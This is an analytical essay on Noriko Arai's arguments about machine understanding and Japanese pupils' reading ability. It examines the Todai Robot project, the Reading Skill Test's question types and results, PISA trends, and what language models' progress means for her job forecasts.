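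Neither of them mentions Arai, but Kurohashi disagrees with her about word vectors. Older language models treated each word as a separate symbol and could take only the last two or three words into account. Neural networks represent a word as a vector with thousands of dimensions, in which "apple" lies close to "mandarin". Kurohashi calls this a space of meaning and says that it allowed machines to handle what words mean. Arai and Ozaki knew about vectors in 2017 and regarded the distances between them as surface closeness. The dispute is over whether a distance learned from how people use words is a distance in meaning. Sometimes it clearly isn't, because opposites such as "hot" and "cold" appear in very similar sentences. But a model uses much more than the distance between two words.

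In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that internal activity corresponding to Texas came before the model's answer, "Austin", although the word "Texas" was not in the question. When they replaced that activity with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Closeness between strings does not explain this result well. The model seems to have used the fact that Dallas is in Texas as an intermediate step, although it had learned that fact from text.

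Mutsumi Imai, who studies how children learn language and is no relation of Shota Imai's argument in any sense, takes the opposite side.

*生成AI時代に求められることばの力と思考力* (2026) contrasts two kinds of inference. A language model works by induction, extracting regularities from data and extending them to the next word. Children work by abduction, guessing at an explanation from incomplete evidence and correcting it later. One two-year-old said *hairu* ("go in") both when climbing into the bath and when climbing out, apparently taking the word to mean stepping over the edge. Children make words part of the body by using them and getting them wrong, and Mutsumi Imai thinks this is why they can then use them freely in new situations.

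Mutsumi Imai's account gives Arai's idea of meaning more substance, because it explains how words come to be connected to things. It also undermines Arai's premise that grasping meaning requires a mathematical theory of it. Imai points out that adults cannot define even "rabbit" for a toddler and can only point at one and say the word. Children learn the meaning without any such theory, so a learner evidently does not need one. The remaining claim is that a learner needs a body, or at least experience of the things that words describe. That may be true, but it concerns how machines learn, and a new theorem would not remove the obstacle.

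### What a pass proves

Satoshi Kurihara, a Keio University professor who heads the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, told Kyodo News that the high marks in 2026 were only natural for a system that absorbs vast amounts of data, just as a calculator beats people at arithmetic. He said universities should rethink exams that test memory and calculation. On this view, candidates have never needed to grasp meaning to answer Todai's questions.

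That would protect Arai's claim about machines. But if passing the exam is no evidence of understanding, then Todai Robot's failure was no evidence of a lack of it, and the project loses much of its value as a measure of what AI cannot do. Arai and Ozaki did treat the failure as evidence, concluding from five years of work on the exam that existing theory could not produce an AI that judges situations accurately and solves problems together with people. The calculator comparison is also too simple, since nobody could have written down in advance the steps for answering a new question about a Japanese text.

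Shota Imai relies instead on the record of past forecasts. In 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT expected machines to need at least twenty years to understand the content of images, and they partly managed it in 2015. Imai's teacher expected AI to understand language by about 2025, and Imai thinks ChatGPT had nearly done so in 2022. These examples are a good reason to distrust anyone who says "never", but they can't show that ChatGPT understands language, because Imai assumes that it does when he counts his teacher's forecast as fulfilled.

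A better test would separate talking about a concept from using it. Mo Yu and colleagues tried this in *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (February 2025), whose title refers to the view that language models repeat patterns without understanding them. They represented physics concepts as abstract patterns on a grid, so that a model could not rely on familiar wording. The models, including GPT-4o and o1, described the concepts well in words but did about 40 percentage points worse than people at recognising them in the grids. Extra training on similar grids helped little, which suggests that the unfamiliar format was not the main problem. Arai's argument predicts this sort of gap. However, the model that came top in Todai's exam was released ten months after the study.

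## What the reading tests found, and what follows for work

Arai's claim about pupils is based on the RST, which she developed with colleagues in testing, psychology and language processing. Arai and Ozaki write that Japan spent five billion yen a year on a national achievement test, but nobody had checked whether secondary pupils could read Japanese at textbook level.

### Six kinds of question

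Each question comes with a passage of about 50 to 200 characters. There are six types:

1. **Sentence structure:** which words in the sentence belong together.
2. **Reference:** what a pronoun or an omitted subject refers to.
3. **Same meaning:** whether two sentences mean the same thing.
4. **Inference:** whether a second sentence follows from the passage, contradicts it or is unrelated.
5. **Pictures:** which of four pictures or tables match the passage.
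6. **Definitions:** which of four examples fit a definition.

Arai and Ozaki thought that the software of 2017 could handle questions about sentence structure, reference and whether two sentences mean the same thing fairly well. They expected it to remain unable to handle questions about inference, pictures and definitions without a sudden and dramatic innovation, because those questions require a grasp of meaning. A pupil who did well only on the types that software could handle might be reading superficially, as software does.

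The dividing line was not firm. *Reading Skill Test to Diagnose Basic Language Skills in Comparison to Machines* (Arai, Todo and colleagues, 2017) classes same-meaning questions, along with inference, as very hard for machines. This matters because pupils score highest on same-meaning questions.

### Ability, difficulty and the 2017 results

Two pupils sitting side by side get different questions, so their totals are not comparable. The team therefore uses item response theory, which places the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty on one scale. In the simplest model, the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

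chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A pupil whose ability is one point above the question's difficulty has a 73 per cent chance of getting it right. The team also removes or rewrites questions on which strong readers do no better than weak ones.

By July 2017 the team had tested 15,290 people, from the last year of primary school to working adults. Arai and Ozaki give these results for public junior high and high schools:

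| Question type | How pupils answer | Correct, first year of junior high | Correct, last year of high school | No better than guessing, first year of junior high | No better than guessing, last year of high school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | pick one | 56.4% | 87.5% | 44.6% | 3.0% |
| Reference | pick one | 55.4% | 86.9% | 46.5% | 2.2% |
| Same meaning | same or different | 67.3% | 90.5% | 58.1% | 8.5% |
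| Inference | yes, no or not known | 50.6% | 74.9% | 68.4% | 19.1% |
| Pictures | all that apply | 26.4% | 53.2% | 57.7% | 4.4% |
| Definitions | all that apply | 23.6% | 51.3% | 62.1% | 14.3% |

Almost all pupils at the high schools in this sample go on to further study. Arai and Ozaki attribute the jump between junior high and high school mainly to entrance exams, which keep weaker readers out of such schools. Pupils at less selective schools would presumably have done worse. In November 2017 data from Arai's slides for a talk on reading, pupils in the last year of high school got 67.0 per cent on inference.

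The guessing columns count pupils whose scores were not statistically higher than guessing would produce, but some of these pupils may still have been reading. For example, a pupil who got eight out of ten same-meaning questions right would count as no better than guessing, because coin flips would do at least as well 5.5 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold. Pupils in the conference study had only four minutes for each question type, so they were likely to answer only a few questions of each type.

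The share of pupils who do no better than guessing also varies a great deal between surveys. Arai and colleagues tested 1,758 pupils at six junior high schools in a city with strong exam results. Only 10.7 per cent of first-years there did no better than guessing on same-meaning questions, compared with 58.1 per cent in the table, although the average scores were 5.5 points apart. On inference, the share among third-years was 42.3 per cent in that city and 49.9 per cent in Arai and Ozaki's sample. The institute that Arai directs, which now runs the test, gives 65.1 per cent for 2018 and concludes that more than half of junior high pupils in some sense cannot read the questions. The averages are a safer guide than these shares, and they are low enough to be worrying.

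### Oceania and the circle

One sentence-structure question uses a passage from a geography textbook, which states that Buddhism has spread mainly in South-East and East Asia, Christianity in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and Islam in North Africa and in West, Central and South-East Asia. Pupils must choose the religion that has spread in Oceania from Hinduism, Christianity, Islam and Buddhism. In the last year of high school, 94.1 per cent chose Christianity, compared with only 58.2 per cent in the first year of junior high and 48.8 per cent in the second.

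Pupils might not have tried on a test that did not affect their grades. Arai and Ozaki reply that only 1 per cent of high school pupils chose Hinduism, which the passage does not mention. So the pupils looked at the passage, though a glance is enough to rule out Hinduism. In NII's pilot survey, 35 per cent of pupils at public junior high schools chose Buddhism, the first religion in the passage.

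In one picture question, students choose which of four drawings show a circle that passes through the origin O and the point (1, 1) and touches the x-axis. Only one is correct. In the first year of junior high, 10.7 per cent of students answered correctly, compared with 45.5 per cent in the last year of high school. Arai and Ozaki find this shocking because the mathematics is taught by the second year of junior high at the latest.

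It is a weak example, though. According to Arai's slides, 42 final-year pupils answered it, so the true figure could easily be 15 points higher or lower. Only the strongest group of readers did well on it, which makes it an unusually hard question. And a pupil who has forgotten what "touches the x-axis" means in geometry will fail however carefully they read. But Arai and colleagues also tried an easier version, in which the circle only had to pass through the origin, and half of third-years in junior high still got it wrong.

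Good readers find most of these questions easy, so they are evidently not trick questions. Yuri Kagimoto, who teaches Japanese at a technical college in Nara, gave some of them to her own students and reported the results in *「論理力を試そう！」テストの実施・分析* (2020). Of 203 first-years, who are the same age as high school first-years, 95.0 per cent got the Oceania question right. On a same-meaning question, 98.5 per cent noticed that "the shogunate ordered the lords to guard the coasts" differs from "the lords ordered the shogunate to guard the coasts". In Arai's data, 71 per cent of high school first-years and 55 per cent of students in the last year of junior high noticed the difference.

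### Do weak readers read like machines?

Arai and Ozaki's main argument is that pupils do worst on the question types that are also hard for machines. Part of that pattern comes from the answer format, because a pupil has to be right about all four pictures to get a picture question right. If pupils judged each picture separately and were right 72 per cent of the time, they would get the whole question right only 27 per cent of the time, which is about what first-years scored. First-years scored 67.3 per cent on same-meaning questions, which need only one judgment between two options. By this rough calculation, they were no worse at judging a picture than at comparing two sentences.

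Inference questions do not have this problem, because each has one right answer out of three. If pupils who don't know an answer pick at random, first-years knew about 26 per cent of the inference answers and about 42 per cent of the sentence-structure answers, a gap that does support Arai.

Pupils' wrong answers are better evidence of surface reading than their average scores. One passage explains that Alex is a name for both men and women, short for the female name Alexandra and the male name Alexander. Pupils then complete the sentence "Alexandra's nickname is". According to Arai's slides, 38 per cent of junior high pupils chose "Alex" and 39 per cent chose "female". Arai, quoted by Kagimoto, explains that many did not know the word for "nickname" and skipped it, since "Alexandra is female" makes perfect sense. Kagimoto saw the same habit in her own students. They read that the enzyme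 amylase breaks down starch but not cellulose, which has a different shape. Some answered that cellulose differs in shape from amylase rather than from starch, apparently because they had joined the start of the sentence to its end.

This is surface reading, but the software of the time read differently. A parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, does not skip words it does not know. Arai and colleagues ran a standard Japanese parser, CaboCha, on the sentence-structure questions. It got 66 per cent right, including the Oceania question, while pupils in the same study averaged 61 per cent in the first year and 70 per cent in the third. CaboCha went wrong mostly where the grammar allowed two readings and only the meaning could decide between them. Pupils found those sentences hard too, but many also failed where grammar alone was enough. The weakest readers therefore lacked a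 skill that the parser had, so "reading like AI" is too kind a description of them.

### What the test measures

In her 2024 slides for the education ministry, Arai reports that the RST's reliability, roughly the share of the variation in scores that does not come from measurement error, is between 0.77 and 0.87, depending on the question type. Every question type meets her minimum of 0.7, though she prefers at least 0.8. The slides also report correlations of 0.38 to 0.71 between RST scores and results on school tests in Saitama Prefecture, where 1 would be a perfect match. The lowest correlation is between same-meaning questions and first-year mathematics, and the highest is between definition questions and primary school Japanese.

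Arai's earlier slides contain much higher correlations, 0.81 to 0.88, between the average RST ability at a high school and how hard that school is to get into. Averaging over a school removes most of the differences between individual pupils, so these figures don't show that the RST predicts an individual pupil's results that well. Arai suspected that reading ability decides which high school a pupil can enter. That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if pupils who are good at schoolwork in general both read better and get into more selective schools.

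The closest thing to an independent check of the RST suggests that it measures general ability. For *リーディングスキルテストのセンター試験および「言語運用力・数理分析力」テストとの相関分析* (2019), Tsunenori Ishioka and Shingo Sugawara gave harder RST questions to 352 first-year students at eight public universities in Tokyo. Ishioka worked at the centre that ran the Center Test, but Sugawara was at Arai's institute and had helped develop the RST. RST scores correlated at 0.50 with the Center Test total, 0.44 with mathematics and only 0.30 with Japanese. Ishioka and Sugawara conclude that the RST measures a vaguely defined basic ability related to academic achievement.

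Arai has a reasonable answer to the low figure for Japanese. By 2024 she was calling what the RST measures *shin-dokkairyoku*, to distinguish it from the reading taught in Japanese lessons. It covers texts that convey information, such as textbooks, manuals and official documents, but not literature or criticism. The students in the study were also a fairly uniform group, which lowers correlations, as Ishioka and Sugawara acknowledge. It is harder to explain why the students' scores on the six types were barely related to one another. Arai's *2017 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* gives correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 between types for 45,000 people of much more varied ability.

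### No evidence of a decline

In her message to schools, published by Benesse, Arai wrote that RST results suggest a growing number of children cannot read texts. She blamed homes without newspapers or family television, where children come across fewer words. The surveys of 2016 to 2018 cannot show an increase, because they have no earlier generation to compare with. Adults misread texts too. According to Kagimoto, Arai was surprised that newspaper editorial writers and economy ministry officials got the amylase question wrong. *リーディングスキルテスト（RST）のご案内*, a brochure for companies from 教育のための科学研究所, reports that only 32.5 per cent of working adults correctly answered a question from a fifth-year primary school textbook.

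The best long-running comparison is PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds in dozens of countries. Japan's rank in reading rose from 15th in 2006 to 4th in 2012, then fell back to 15th in 2018, the year of Arai's book. In 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Students Earn Top Scores among OECD Countries in PISA*, Japan scored 503 points in reading, 13 fewer than in 2022, but ranked fourth overall and first in the OECD. OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* gives an OECD average of 461, about 14 points lower than in 2022, and equates 20 points very roughly with a year of schooling. The declines in Japan and across the OECD were therefore each equivalent to perhaps two-thirds of a year of schooling.

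A top rank in PISA does not refute Arai, because PISA compares Japanese pupils with pupils elsewhere, while the RST measures whether they can read their own textbooks. Japanese pupils could do well on the first and badly on the second if many pupils everywhere read badly. But the ranking counts against treating weak reading as a peculiarly Japanese failure. Jiji Press' *Japan School Achievement Test Flags Gaps in Proportions, Reading* (2026) reports persistent weakness in reading at junior high schools on Japan's national test. It also reports that the test's difficulty changes from year to year, so the results cannot settle whether reading has declined.

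### What Arai wants schools to do

Arai's main aim is for pupils to be able to read their textbooks by the time they leave junior high school. She and Ozaki set the target at 80 per cent or more. To make time, they suggest cutting by about half the work pupils do in Japanese lessons on guessing how a writer feels. Pupils would instead read graphs, check sources and learn, for example, that "if A then B" does not imply "if B then A". They also want the government to reconsider new lessons in programming and English, which they think are wasted on pupils who cannot read.

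In a 2022 lecture, summarised in Iida City's *令和４年10月29日長野県図書館大会基調講演報告* (2023), Arai recommended old-fashioned classroom methods, including timed copying, dictation, and reading history and geography as well as stories. She objected to fill-in-the-gap worksheets because they teach pupils to memorise keywords, a skill in which AI will outperform them. Toda City, near Tokyo, has built the six question types into its guidance for teachers, who ask pupils what a word means, what "it" refers to and what the missing subject of a sentence is.

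The evidence that this works is much weaker than the evidence that the problem exists. The summary of the final report on Arai's research grant describes training methods and lesson plans developed with Toda and Tokyo's Itabashi Ward, but no measured gain in reading. A convincing trial would compare similar classes with and without the new lessons. Simply telling children to read more has little support, because Arai's questionnaires showed no meaningful link between RST ability and reading habits. The RST data also show reading ability levelling off in high school. When Rika Kuwahara raised this in the interview *A Warning About Japan's Future?* (2018), Arai answered that it was "definitely not true" that older pupils cannot improve. Her example, which is a reason for hope but hardly evidence about schools, was a woman she had once heard speak, who had become formidably logical in her speech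 while fighting a wrongful conviction.

### From reading to jobs

Arai and Ozaki's forecast about work starts from four kinds of job that they thought AI could not do:

1. work without fixed inputs and outputs;
2. work where right and wrong are hard to define;
3. work that requires learning from very few cases;
4. work that creates a new kind of business.

They expected demand for all four to hold steady or grow. Learning from few cases and creating businesses take rare talent, which schools cannot mass-produce. But anyone who can look, read, listen, write and speak well could do the other two, so they thought a country that taught everybody these ordinary skills would have nothing to fear from AI. They considered reading the most important because workers will have to keep learning new jobs from documents, without a teacher. In Kuwahara's interview, Arai repeated her forecast that AI would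 do half of white-collar work in 2030, and said Japan would be ready if pupils leaving junior high could score 80 per cent on the RST.

The forecast assumed that machines would stay bad at the kinds of reading that require grasping meaning. Outsiders can't easily try language models on the RST itself, because its makers keep most questions secret for reuse, but models have done well on similar tasks. *Text understanding in GPT-4 versus humans* (2025) reports that GPT-4 matched people on a standard comprehension test and correctly inferred things that the text left unstated. Itabashi and Matsubayashi (2024), in *物語文に対する大規模言語モデルの読解能力の分析*, tested GPT-4 on 108 questions about stories from Japanese high school entrance exams. It scored far above chance but was weaker where the answer depended on a small detail. Both studies used a model that is now several generations old. Inference, where pupils'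 weakness was clearest, no longer separates people from machines.

Machines now also do some open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a rate of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Many freelance projects have no single right answer, so this is progress on work that Arai and Ozaki expected humans to keep doing.

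The index is a limited test of their forecast. Clients have already described the freelance projects in words and files, whereas Arai and Ozaki's odd-job worker has to find out what is wrong in a customer's house. The best agent still failed on more than half of the projects, and the index measures what AI can do, not how many people have lost work to it. But the trend counts against the promise that good readers would be safe, because much of their paid work can be done remotely, from documents.

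In her own slides, Arai lists care work and snow clearing as jobs that are hard to mechanise, and warns that AI may replace highly trained professionals. If so, a job's safety depends on how hard it is to mechanise, and a poor reader who clears snow may be less likely to be replaced than a paralegal who reads very well. The RST surveys also do not track test-takers into work. The brochure for companies mentions a considerable correlation between RST results and productivity, but that claim is based on interviews and comes from the organisation that sells the test.

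### Reading what AI writes

By 2024 Arai had a different reason for teaching children to read: they would need to catch a language model's hallucinations. She told the education ministry that schools should teach reading before they discuss using generative AI in lessons, and that teachers should use it only for work they can check themselves.

This reason is stronger than the forecast about jobs. It requires only that machines are sometimes wrong, not that they lack a grasp of meaning, so it applies even to a model that can pass Todai's exam. Fewer errors would weaken it, though rare errors are also easier to miss. The RST covers only part of the skill needed to catch errors, because a pupil could understand every word of ChatGPT's false sentence about Babur and still not know enough history to doubt it.
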